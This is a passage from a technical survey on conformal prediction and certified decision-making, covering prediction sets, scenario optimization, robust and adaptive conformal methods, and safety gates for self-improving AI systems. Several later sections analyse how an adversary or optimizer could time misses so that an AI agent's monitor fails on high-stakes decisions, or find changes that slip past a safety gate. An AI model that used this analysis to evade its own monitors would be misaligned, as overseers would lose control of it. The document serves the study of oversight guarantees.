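If the prediction set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst-case loss is 10 for no action, 7 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 3 for more tests. The doctor therefore orders more tests, with a certified loss of at most 3. If the set contains only pneumonia, the rule picks antibiotics, with a certified loss of 0. With the trivial set, the doctor can still order more tests, with a certified loss of at most 6.

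Simeone (2026) writes out the one-step proof for a single observation in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. Whenever the set contains the true outcome, the utility is at least its lowest value over the set. The certificate can therefore fail only when the set excludes the true outcome, which happens with probability at most α on average over inputs.

This argument doesn't depend on how many treatments there are or how the doctor picks one. When the set contains the true disease, the worst-case utilities of all treatments are correct at the same time. A program could search a billion treatments for the highest certificate without making the certificate less reliable. The optimizer's curse doesn't arise because the certificates can fail only when the set misses the true disease, and that error is the same for every treatment.

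This works only if the utility function is exact. If a model estimates how well each treatment works for each disease, its errors differ between treatments, and a search can find treatments whose benefit the model overestimates.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, for α below 50%, the max-min rule is the best way to use prediction sets when the decision maker knows only their coverage. Using only prediction sets does not lower the highest achievable average certificate, even compared with policies computed with full knowledge of the distribution. For each input, the outcomes for which the best such policy achieves its certificate form a prediction set. These sets have coverage of at least 1−α, and the max-min rule applied to them certifies at least as much as the original certificate.

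The rule ignores how likely the outcomes in the set are. If pneumonia has a 94% probability and COVID-19 has a 5% probability, the doctor still orders more tests, as if both were equally likely. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that this caution may not suit a particular user, and that a prediction set alone doesn't determine how to act. They also note that applied papers sometimes misdescribe marginal coverage as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

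### Certificates that fail for one action

Averaging coverage over inputs matters especially here because maximizing the certificate tends to concentrate the misses on particular inputs. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), uses a model's estimated probabilities to decide how much coverage each input should get. It gives less coverage to inputs where certainty would reduce utility the most. A single parameter controls this trade-off, and RAC uses the calibration data to set it so that average coverage is at least 1−α.

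Suppose 90% of patients need no treatment and are certain to have a utility of 10, the maximum. The other 10% can take a standard treatment, which always gives 6, or a drug that gives 10 to patients with a certain gene variant and 0 to those without it. Half of this group has the variant, but the doctor can't test for it. The doctor can honestly certify a utility of 6 for this group, which makes the average certified utility across all patients 9.6. But at α = 0.05, the doctor can give the whole group the drug and certify 10 for everyone, the highest possible average. This certificate is valid because it is correct for 95% of patients. Yet it is wrong for half of the patients who take the drug, and the group's average utility is 5 instead of the 6 it would get from the standard treatment.

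Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, rule this out by requiring coverage of at least 1−α among the cases that receive each action:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the max-min rule chooses a) ≥ 1−α for every action a.

In the example, the certificate for the drug would have to be correct for 95% of the patients who take it, so the doctor could no longer certify a utility of 10 for them.

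These groups are harder to calibrate than a fixed group, such as patients under 25, because changing the sets changes which patients receive each action. The method gives each action its own parameter and fits all the parameters together by quantile regression, building on the work of Gibbs and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues prove that the requirement holds for every action if the data are exchangeable. Any sets that satisfy it give a policy whose certificate is valid for each action, but another policy with this property may be better.

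On the X-ray task at α = 0.05, the method was the only one of those compared that reached the coverage target for every action, and it made far fewer critical errors. Its average certificate was slightly lower than RAC's. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the test images, while the other methods never did. Its sets averaged 3.37 labels, only slightly more than RAC's 3.25, but both averages are close to the maximum of four, so the sets often excluded no disease.

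Coverage for each action is still an average over everyone who receives it. If the easy patients, who make up 90% of the total, also took the drug and always benefited, the certificate would be correct for 95% of patients on the drug, and the requirement would again permit a 50% failure rate among the other 10%.

### When a miss is very costly

A certificate limits how often the utility falls short but not by how much. Wang and Dobriban therefore consider the expected loss. Suppose the set covers with probability at least 1−α at the given input. If the worst loss from an action is L_in for outcomes in the set and L_out for outcomes outside it, its expected loss is at most

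L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in).

In the worst case, the outcome is the most harmful one in the set with probability 1−α and the most harmful one outside it with probability α. The best action is the one with the lowest expected harm in this worst case.

Suppose the set contains only pneumonia and α = 0.05. With the losses in the table, antibiotics have a bound of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 and more tests have a bound of 3.15, so the doctor prescribes antibiotics. Wang and Dobriban also use a version of the table in which severe mismatches have ten times the loss. Giving antibiotics to a patient with COVID-19 then has a loss of 70, which raises the bound for antibiotics to 3.5. The bound for more tests stays at 3.15, so the doctor orders more tests instead. The max-min rule would still pick antibiotics because it depends only on outcomes in the set.

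In experiments with the higher mismatch losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while the new method's average loss stayed stable. The new method also made almost no critical mistakes. With the original losses, it again made fewer critical mistakes than RAC, but its average loss was slightly higher.

The formula requires conditional coverage, which the algorithm can't guarantee. Wang and Dobriban derive the rule under that assumption and then apply it to sets with marginal coverage, so the evidence for the rule's performance is empirical. Marginal coverage still implies a weaker bound. If no loss exceeds B, the average loss is at most the average of L_in over inputs plus αB. With B = 100 and α = 0.05, αB is 5, however unevenly the misses are distributed across inputs.

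### Decisions optimized against sampled cases

An older method, the scenario approach, optimizes the decision directly against the data, without prediction sets. A designer collects N independent cases and, among the decisions that work for all of them, finds the one that minimizes the objective.

Suppose a farmer mixes three kinds of feed and wants the cheapest mix that meets the needs of all 1,650 animals in a sample from a large population. The violation probability V is the probability that the mix is inadequate for a new animal. Since the farmer tailored the mix to the sample, it might do much worse on other animals.

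Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a limit on how much worse. If the decision consists of d numbers and the optimization problem is convex, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ from i = 0 to d−1 of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1−ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. The right side is the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Convexity means roughly that any blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, as it is for feed mixes.

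For N = 1,650, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the three terms are about 0.00000006, 0.000001 and 0.0000087. They add up to about one in 100,000, so the farmer can be 99.999% confident that the mix is inadequate for at most 1% of animals. The bound holds for every distribution of animals, and it is exact for some problems, so no better bound is possible in general.

The guarantee still holds after optimization because the optimizer can adapt to only a few cases. A support case is one whose removal would change the optimal decision, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. The farmer would have found the same cheapest mix using at most three of the animals, so the other 1,647 act as a test set that the mix has passed.

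A ranking argument bounds the average violation probability. Adding a new animal to the sample brings the total to N+1. The old mix can be inadequate for the new animal only if adding that animal changes the optimal mix, which makes it a support case in the larger sample. At most d of the N+1 animals are support cases, and each animal is equally likely to be the new one. The average violation probability is therefore at most d/(N+1), which is 3/1,651 or 0.18% in the example.

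*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimization with one variable, the threshold. The threshold is the smallest number at least as large as every calibration error left after discarding the r largest. With N calibration errors, the average miss rate is then at most (r+1)/(N+1). For the 19 blood-pressure patients, discarding the largest error gives 2/20, which matches the earlier calculation for α = 0.1.

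More variables require more cases. With ten variables and the same confidence, limiting the violation probability to 1% takes 2,942 cases, and limiting it to 0.1% takes 29,513. But a decision with many variables may still depend on only a few cases. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) describes a bound that uses the number of support cases found in the data instead of the number of variables. The bound also applies to non-convex problems, provided that the decision doesn't depend on the order of the cases and that adding a case changes the decision if and only if the decision failed that case. With 1,650 cases, three of them support cases, the bound is about 1.3% at the same confidence.

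The designer can also use the same data to certify a property they didn't optimize for. Suppose the farmer later checks whether the mix provides 10% more protein than each animal needs, and finds that it falls short for 20 of the 1,650 animals. Carè and colleagues add these 20 to the three support cases and apply the same formula. The probability that the mix falls short for a new animal is then at most about 3.4%, compared with 1.2% in the sample.

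The scenario approach requires knowing, for each sampled case, whether each possible decision would have worked. The farmer can calculate this from the animals' needs, and an engineer with an accurate simulator can test any controller on any recorded disturbance. But a doctor's records show only how each patient responded to the drug they took.

### When the action changes the outcome

If the action influences the outcome, each action a has its own potential outcome Y(a). Each patient has one blood-pressure drop that would follow from drug 1, another from drug 2, and so on. A clinic can calibrate a separate prediction set for each drug, so that each set contains that drug's potential outcome with probability at least 1−α. But the sets can now miss for different patients, and choosing between them can favor the sets that miss.

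As with the best of N draws, the miss probabilities can add up. With K actions, coverage for the chosen one is at least 1−Kα, which is only 50% for ten drugs and α = 0.05.

Coverage can fall this low. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of patient and ten drugs. For patients of type 1, the interval for drug 1 is 20 to 30 mmHg, but the true drop is 0. The same is true of drug 2 for type 2, and so on up to drug 10 for type 10. Every other interval is 5 to 15 mmHg and contains the true drop. Each drug's interval is wrong for one type in 20, so each has exactly 95% coverage. But the max-min rule picks drug 1 for type 1 because its lower limit is 20 and the other drugs' lower limits are 5. For the same reason, it picks the drug with the wrong interval for types 2 to 10. The chosen interval is therefore wrong for half of all patients, who each have a certified drop of 20 mmHg and an actual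 drop of 0.

If the ten sets miss independently and a set that misses always looks better than one that covers, the chosen set misses 40% of the time, so coverage can be lost without a carefully arranged pattern of errors. Jin and Ren's method for candidates from a common pool doesn't help here, because one patient's responses to ten different drugs aren't exchangeable.

Dividing α by K would again restore 95% coverage, but here each drug needs its own calibration patients. Ten drugs need at least 1,990 patients in total, and 1,000 drugs need about 20 million.

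### Calibrating the choice itself

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, avoid this loss by requiring coverage only for the action that the sets lead to. If C(x, a) is the prediction set for action a, and π(x) is the action that the max-min rule chooses from these sets, policy-coupled coverage means that

P(Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X))) ≥ 1−α.

The worst-case utility of the chosen action is then a valid certificate by the same one-step proof as before.

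The definition is circular, since the sets determine the action and the action determines which set must cover the outcome. Zheng and Jin avoid this by fixing the choice first. They use records of each person's features, the action taken and the outcome, along with the probability that the earlier policy took that action.

1. Fit a model of the outcome under each action to the first part of the records.
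2. Use the second part to settle on a policy that picks one action for every input.
3. In the third part, keep only the records in which the action taken matches the one this policy would choose. Weight each by one divided by the probability of that action under the earlier policy.
4. Use these weighted records to calibrate the prediction sets, and construct the sets so that the max-min rule still chooses the same actions.

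By step 3 there is only one action per person, so the rest is weighted conformal prediction. Coverage is at least 1−α at any sample size if the earlier policy's probabilities are known. If they are unknown, Zheng and Jin suggest estimating them, which loses some accuracy.

If the earlier policy picked among K actions at random, about one record in K matches. At α = 0.05, an informative certificate requires 19 matching records, so the third part must contain about 19 × K records. This is 190 for ten drugs and 19,000 for 1,000 drugs, far fewer than are needed when each drug's intervals must be valid separately. The method can't certify an action that the earlier policy never took, because no records match it.

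Zheng and Jin compare this requirement with a stronger one, coverage under every fixed policy, and prove that the highest achievable average certificate is the same under both. Given sets with policy-coupled coverage, one can replace the set for every rejected action with the trivial set. This can only lower the worst-case utilities of rejected actions, so the max-min rule makes the same choices with the same certificates. Any fixed policy then picks, in each case, either a rejected action, whose trivial set always covers the outcome, or the same action as the rule, so its sets miss no more often than the rule's.

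The equivalence applies only to this highest value. A particular collection of sets can have policy-coupled coverage and still be wrong about every rejected action. For example, it might predict that a drug would lower blood pressure by 0 to 2 mmHg when the true drop would be 25 mmHg. The rule would never choose that drug, so the certificate would stay valid, but patients would miss the better treatment.

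### Which customers to email

Zheng and Jin tested the method on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. A random two-thirds had received an advertising email, and the outcome was whether a customer visited the website. They assigned the following utilities.

| | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For miscoverage levels from 2% to 20%, the new method's coverage stayed close to the target. Its average certificate was also higher than that of RAC, which builds one set per customer and does not account for the effect of the email. RAC's coverage was above the target here, but slightly below it in a simulation with three actions. In that simulation, an uncalibrated model of each action's outcomes also fell below the target, even though it used more data for fitting.

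The gain came from two sources. At small α, the new method could more often rule out a visit by a customer who got no email, which raises the certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. At larger α, it sent more emails. For nearly every customer it chose to email, the prediction set contained only "visit", so the certificate was 0.90.

A higher average certificate doesn't necessarily mean a higher average utility, as a simplified version of the problem shows. Suppose 10% of customers visit without an email and 20% visit with one, and customers can't be told apart in advance. At α = 0.2, the highest average certificate comes from emailing one customer in seven, predicting that those customers will visit, and predicting that everyone else won't. Overall coverage is exactly 80%, and the average certificate is 0.47, compared with 0.40 if nobody gets an email. But the prediction is wrong for 80% of the emailed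 customers, and their average utility is 0.26, compared with 0.385 if they hadn't been emailed.

As in the example of the drug and the gene variant, the method's allowed misses fall on the actions with the most impressive certificates. Coverage for each action would prevent this, but the method of Zhu and colleagues assumes that the action doesn't influence the outcome.

### Large action spaces and chosen situations

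There are too many possible plans, programs and long texts to have records of each one. In the earlier example, where each plan has 30 yes-or-no choices, the two-stage method would need about 20 billion randomly chosen plans in its third part. Records from a policy that already favors good plans would match more often. The number of records needed then depends on how much more likely the new policy makes its chosen plans than the old policy did, a ratio that a cap on the policy limits directly.

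Zhu and colleagues also restrict their theory to a finite list of actions. For a continuous range, such as a drug dose, they suggest dividing it into a finite number of steps, which keeps the guarantee for those steps, but a finer division leaves fewer calibration cases per step. They also suggest letting the parameter vary smoothly with the action, but this would require a new proof. The scenario approach allows continuous decisions, but its bound becomes useless when the number of support cases approaches the number of sampled cases.

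Every method in this section assumes that new patients, customers or animals arrive in the same way as those in the data. That assumption fails if an AI agent ranks possible tasks by certified utility and takes on only the highest, and recording more actions would not fix this. In the simplified email problem, the certificates are valid for 80% of all customers, but an agent that dealt only with the customers with the highest certificate would have 20% coverage.

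## Guarantees stated against an adversary

Some guarantees allow for an adversary by relaxing the assumption that new cases arrive in the same way as those in the data. Robust conformal prediction lets the adversary alter each input slightly after it arrives. Adaptive conformal inference lets the adversary choose every input and outcome, but guarantees only an average miss rate over many rounds.

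### Small changes to an input

An attacker can often fool an image classifier with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Ordinary prediction sets then lose coverage, because the altered image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. Robust conformal prediction is designed to produce sets that contain the true outcome with probability at least 1−α after any change of length up to a fixed radius ε.

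Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe two ways to do this.

- **At calibration:** replace each calibration error with the largest error that any change within the radius could cause, and compute the threshold from these worst-case errors.
- **At prediction:** keep the ordinary threshold, but include every outcome whose error would be at most that threshold for some input within the radius of the one received.

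In the first version, the worst-case errors of the calibration examples and the new, unaltered input are exchangeable, so the new input's worst-case error is below the threshold with probability at least 1−α. No actual attack can cause an error larger than this worst case. In the second version, the original input lies within the radius of the altered one, so the set includes everything the ordinary set for the original would have included.

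Suppose tampering with a record can move the prediction for any of the 19 blood-pressure patients by up to 2 mmHg in either direction. Each patient's worst-case error is then 2 mmHg larger than the ordinary error, so the threshold for α = 0.1 rises from 8.7 to 10.7 mmHg.

For a neural network, the worst error within a radius is hard to find. Verification algorithms bound it by tracking how much each layer's output can change. Exact bounds are slow to compute, so faster algorithms use loose bounds, which make the prediction sets larger but keep them valid.

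Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's outputs. These averages change slowly from one input to the next, whatever the network. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the model assigns a label to a fraction p of the noisy copies. After a change of length r, this fraction is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a label that wins at least 61% of the copies therefore keeps its majority. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that this can take 2,000 runs of the model for each input.

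### Coverage and set size under attack

Jeary and colleagues attacked the test images of three standard data sets. The coverage target was 90%. Each cell shows the coverage and the average number of labels in the prediction set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Randomized smoothing | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
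| Smoothing with transformed scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verification at prediction | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| Verification at calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

The attack lowered the unprotected sets' coverage by only one or two points, while verification made the sets about two to three and a half times as large. The protected sets are larger because they guard against every change within the radius, including ones the attack didn't find, and loose bounds enlarge them further. Attacks lowered coverage more in a simulation where the model predicted the total reward of moving agents. The strongest attack cut unprotected coverage to 74.5% on one task. Verification kept coverage above 96%, with intervals about 65–75% longer.

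These networks were small. Jeary and colleagues expect exact verification to be infeasible for large networks and the faster bounds to be too loose to be useful.

A less compute-intensive approach is to run a real attack on the calibration images and use the resulting errors. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target. In the results below, the calibration attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The rows differ in the strength of the attacks used to train the model.

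| Training attack (levels) | Coverage, test attack of 2 | Coverage, test attack of 8 | Coverage, test attack of 14 | Labels per set, test attack of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

When the test attack matched the calibration attack, coverage was near the target in every row, and training on attacked images made the sets much smaller. But for the two models trained on the strongest attacks, coverage fell to about 70% when the test attack was weaker than the calibration attack. These models may have learned to recognize strong attacks of this type. Calibrating on one attack protects only against that attack, whereas using the worst-case error over the whole radius also protects against weaker ones.

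### Why a radius doesn't limit a search

The robust guarantee still averages over the original inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their method requires the unaltered input to be exchangeable with the calibration data, and that it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular input, class or subpopulation. If the robust prediction sets miss the true label for every image of some rare kind, a search that picks such images will find misses without altering any image.

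The radius is also tiny compared with the space a search can cover. In the CIFAR-10 experiment the radius was 0.03, while the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is about 55 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a radius of 0.03 is enough to change one color value of one pixel by about 8 of 255 levels.

A radius large enough to cover the whole space would replace each calibration error with the worst error at any input, which usually makes the prediction sets trivial. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that methods that bound a shift in the whole distribution behave similarly, with sets growing toward containing every class as the permitted shift increases.

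Some attackers control only certain features of an input. For these attackers, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) looks for a representation of network traffic that their changes do not affect. Such a representation removes the need for a radius, but coverage can still be uneven across the remaining features.

Robust sets can be combined with the earlier limits on selection. If an optimizer picks one of N random draws and then alters it within the radius, the probability of a miss is still at most Nα, because for each draw, the probability that some alteration within the radius causes a miss is at most α.

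Randomized smoothing can also certify, for each input separately, that small changes to the input won't alter the model's prediction. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the certificate covers only the prediction's stability, and a stable prediction may still be wrong. A developer can run the model at any input as often as necessary to check stability, but can't observe the true outcome there.

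Zargarbashi and colleagues give up this per-input guarantee to save computation. Their test runs the model once instead of 1,950 times, not counting the runs that produce the prediction. It guarantees that, on average, it approves a prediction changed by an attack for at most 5% of all inputs. On a large image data set, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full method. If every permitted error occurred, an attack would have changed about 9% of the approved predictions, and a search could concentrate on those images.

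### A miss rate for any sequence

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about where inputs or outcomes come from. In each round, the method outputs a prediction set, learns the true outcome and adjusts the level for the next round. If α is the target miss rate and α_t is the level in round t, the update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t),

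where err_t is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, so the next set tends to be larger. A round without a miss raises it by 0.0005. Below level 0 the method outputs the trivial set, and above level 1 it outputs the empty set.

The guarantee takes three steps to derive.

1. Below 0, the trivial set can't miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, the empty set always misses, so the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1+γ.
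2. Add up the updates over T rounds. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (Tα − number of misses).
3. Rearrange this to get: miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

By step 1, the miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The bound follows from arithmetic without any probability, so it holds even if an adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome. For γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 181/T.

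| Rounds | Bound on the deviation from 10% | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.1 percentage points | 12.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.18 percentage points | 10.02% |

The last column follows from the same equation. Extra misses lower the level, which can fall at most 0.105 below its starting value, so the number of misses never exceeds 10% of the rounds by more than 21. The bound in the middle column is wider because it also covers the case of too few misses.

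Gibbs and Candès used this step size to predict the volatility of stock prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction sets with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the coverage of the adaptive sets stayed close to the 90% target.

The method's guarantee can be this strong because it doesn't cover any single round. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee for the next case is impossible for arbitrary sequences unless the method outputs the whole space. A long-run coverage rate is much easier to achieve. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a baseline that meets the target exactly by cycling through trivial and empty sets. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a correct long-run rate doesn't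 ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

Protection against an adversary can also do harm when there isn't one. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), holding the long-run rate very close to the target can make coverage oscillate from round to round, even when the data are independent draws from one source. A method can avoid this if it lets its long-run rate deviate from the target by an amount that shrinks as slowly as 1/√T, which is much looser than the 1/T bound above.

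### Where the permitted misses fall

Adaptive conformal inference needs feedback after every round on whether its prediction set contained the true value. A monitor for an AI agent would need this feedback on whether each action was safe, including the actions it blocked. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies partial feedback against an adversary that reacts to earlier decisions, but like adaptive conformal inference, it targets a long-run miss rate.

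Even with full feedback, an adversary can choose the rounds on which the sets miss. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions and every thousandth one could cause serious harm. The sets could miss on all 100 of those decisions, which would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

The update rule makes this easier. If the first 999 sets all contain the truth, the level rises from 0.1 to about 0.6, so the next set is built for only about 40% coverage. A long run of predictable behavior weakens the protection just before the decision that matters. The adversary can also cause misses from the start, because with this step size the first 23 sets can all miss the truth before the level drops below zero.

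The long-run rate also relies on later rounds to compensate for earlier misses. If a miss in round 500 causes an explosion that destroys a chemical plant, there are no later rounds. One miss in 500 rounds is far below the 10% target, so the guarantee would have held throughout.

### Controlling the loss of decisions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update to decisions, without prediction sets. A setting λ controls how aggressively a system acts, for example how fast a factory robot works. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates

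λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the target average loss and η is the step size. High losses make the system more cautious.

The theorem requires a safe setting λ_safe. If λ stays at or below it for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds must be at most ε, whatever the adversary does. If λ starts no more than one step below the safe setting, the average loss after t rounds, for t of at least K, is at most

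ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

With η = 0.1, K = 5 and λ starting 1 unit above the safe setting, the excess after 1,000 rounds is at most 1.5 percentage points. The proof again sums the updates.

This guarantee bounds the loss of the chosen actions without limiting the optimizer. A planner could search any number of actions for the highest predicted utility, subject to a predicted loss of at most λ. If the search exploits errors in the predicted loss, the observed losses rise and λ falls until the planner has to use its safe action. The guarantee therefore depends on having such an action. In set prediction, the set of all possible outcomes is always a safe fallback, but a vehicle in traffic may have no safe action.

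Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least 2 meters from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Avoids prediction sets | 24.7–27.2 s | 4.6–5.2 m | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes |
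| Adjusts λ slowly (η = 50) | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ faster (η = 100 to 1,000) | 16.2–17.4 s | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.1–1.3 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.3 m | No |

Every planner met the 2-meter target, including the one that ignored people and collided. The faster updates prevented collisions in this scene, but the theorem doesn't explain why, since it only bounds the average. Lekeufack and colleagues also report that the planner using prediction sets sometimes had to stop because its sets left no free path, and pedestrians then walked into it.

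### Approving changes without end

When a single failure is irreversible, the total number of failures matters more than their rate. An error rate of one in a million still leads to unlimited errors over unlimited decisions. The same applies to policies updated over rounds if each round carries a fixed small risk.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this problem for an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself, each of which a gate accepts or rejects. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th change if the change is unsafe, and TPR_n the probability that it accepts the change if the change is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δ_n to be finite, so that total risk is bounded, and the sum of the TPR_n to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

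These goals conflict, for example, when no evidence available to the gate is more than 100 times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones. TPR_n is then at most 100 × δ_n for any gate. If the δ_n add up to 1, the gate can accept at most 100 safe changes on average, however many the system proposes.

Scrivens's main theorem also covers evidence with no such maximum ratio. Hölder's inequality gives

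TPR_n ≤ C × δ_n^β

for some β below 1. If δ_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, and large likelihood ratios are rare enough, one can choose β so that pβ exceeds 1. The TPR_n then have a finite sum.

The theorem assumes that risk falls at this rate, but a developer can choose a slower schedule. For δ_n = 1/(n ln²n), starting at n = 2, total risk is still finite, and Scrivens concedes that a gate may then meet both goals. If the evidence follows two overlapping normal distributions, the best gate meets both, because the ratio of TPR_n to δ_n grows faster than any power of ln n and the sum of the TPR_n is therefore infinite. Finite total risk doesn't always limit the number of good changes.

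Progress can still be very slow. Scrivens calculates the maximum average number of safe changes a gate can accept when the δ_n add up to 1 and the two normal distributions are one standard deviation apart. The last column applies the same formula to a gate that takes 23 independent measurements of each change.

| Proposed changes | One measurement | 23 independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 99 |
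| 10,000 | 33 | about 8,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | about 517,000 |

The low ceiling therefore depends on the assumption that the gate never gets better evidence. The number of independent measurements only has to grow in proportion to ln n for the gate to keep accepting about half of all safe changes while δ_n falls as 1/n². But independent measurements may be hard to obtain, because tests often miss the same problems. The evidence may also be much weaker than in the table. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations for three physical systems in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). At 0.091, matching the last column would take about 2,800 measurements per change.

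The calculation also counts risk as if every proposal were unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, the δ_n can add up to 100 before the gate accepts one unsafe change on average. With 10,000 proposals and one measurement each, the ceiling on safe changes then rises from 33 to about 915.

Another assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no evidence rules out an unsafe change. Scrivens proposes avoiding the limit with mathematical proof. Suppose a verified system has a safety margin m, and a change of size s reduces the margin by at most L × s. Then every change smaller than m/L is safe, and a gate can accept all of them without risk.

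The theorem applies to any rule that accepts or rejects, as long as the overlap assumption holds. The size check avoids the theorem's limit because small changes are never unsafe, which violates that assumption. A classifier that used the size of the change as evidence could avoid it in the same way, although Scrivens presents this as an advantage of verification over classification.

The size check also doesn't allow unlimited improvement. Infinitely many changes can pass it, but all of them must keep the system close to the original verified one, and moving further requires a new proof. Scrivens estimates that only about two training steps fit within the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model.

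In a test on the language model GPT-2, a change counted as safe if it less than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. All 50 sampled changes within the limit were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a precaution. An optimizer that searches for harmful directions could find one where perplexity rises faster than this estimate allows, and the limit would no longer guarantee safety.

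## Assumptions that bound the error at a single input

Scrivens's size check can approve one particular change to a system because it assumes a limit on how fast harm grows with distance from a verified starting point. Assumptions of this kind can bound the error at the input an optimizer picks, which no distribution-free method can do with informative sets when inputs never repeat. But the bound can fail where the assumption is wrong, and a search may find those places.

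### A limit on how fast outcomes change

Suppose the average outcome f(x) satisfies a Lipschitz bound, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If a measured input lies at distance r from x, then f(x) differs from the average outcome at that input by at most Lr. If the measurement can be off by up to E, then f(x) differs from the measured value by at most Lr + E.

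For example, suppose a clinic knows that a drug's average effect changes by at most 0.5 mmHg per milligram of dose. It has measured an average drop of 12 mmHg at 40 mg, accurate to within 1 mmHg. The average drop at 44 mg must then be between 9 and 15 mmHg. A range for individual patients would also need a limit on how much they vary around the average.

The bound involves no probability and holds at every dose at once. Even if an optimizer compares the ranges for a million doses and then selects one, the range for that dose is as reliable as any other.

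If the true limit is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average at 44 mg can be off by 3.4 mmHg instead of 3, so a small error in L does little harm here. The greater danger is that L fails somewhere, because it must hold everywhere. If blood pressure falls by an extra 30 mmHg between 43 and 44 mg, the true L is at least 30, and no measurement below 43 mg would reveal it. Barber and colleagues trace the impossibility theorem to this kind of possibility, a discontinuity at the new input.

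### How much data smoothness requires

A Lipschitz bound is useful only near measured inputs, and covering the whole input space quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and every input must be within 0.1 of a measured input in every feature, each measurement covers a width of 0.2 per feature. Covering one feature then takes 5 measurements, and covering d features takes 5^d.

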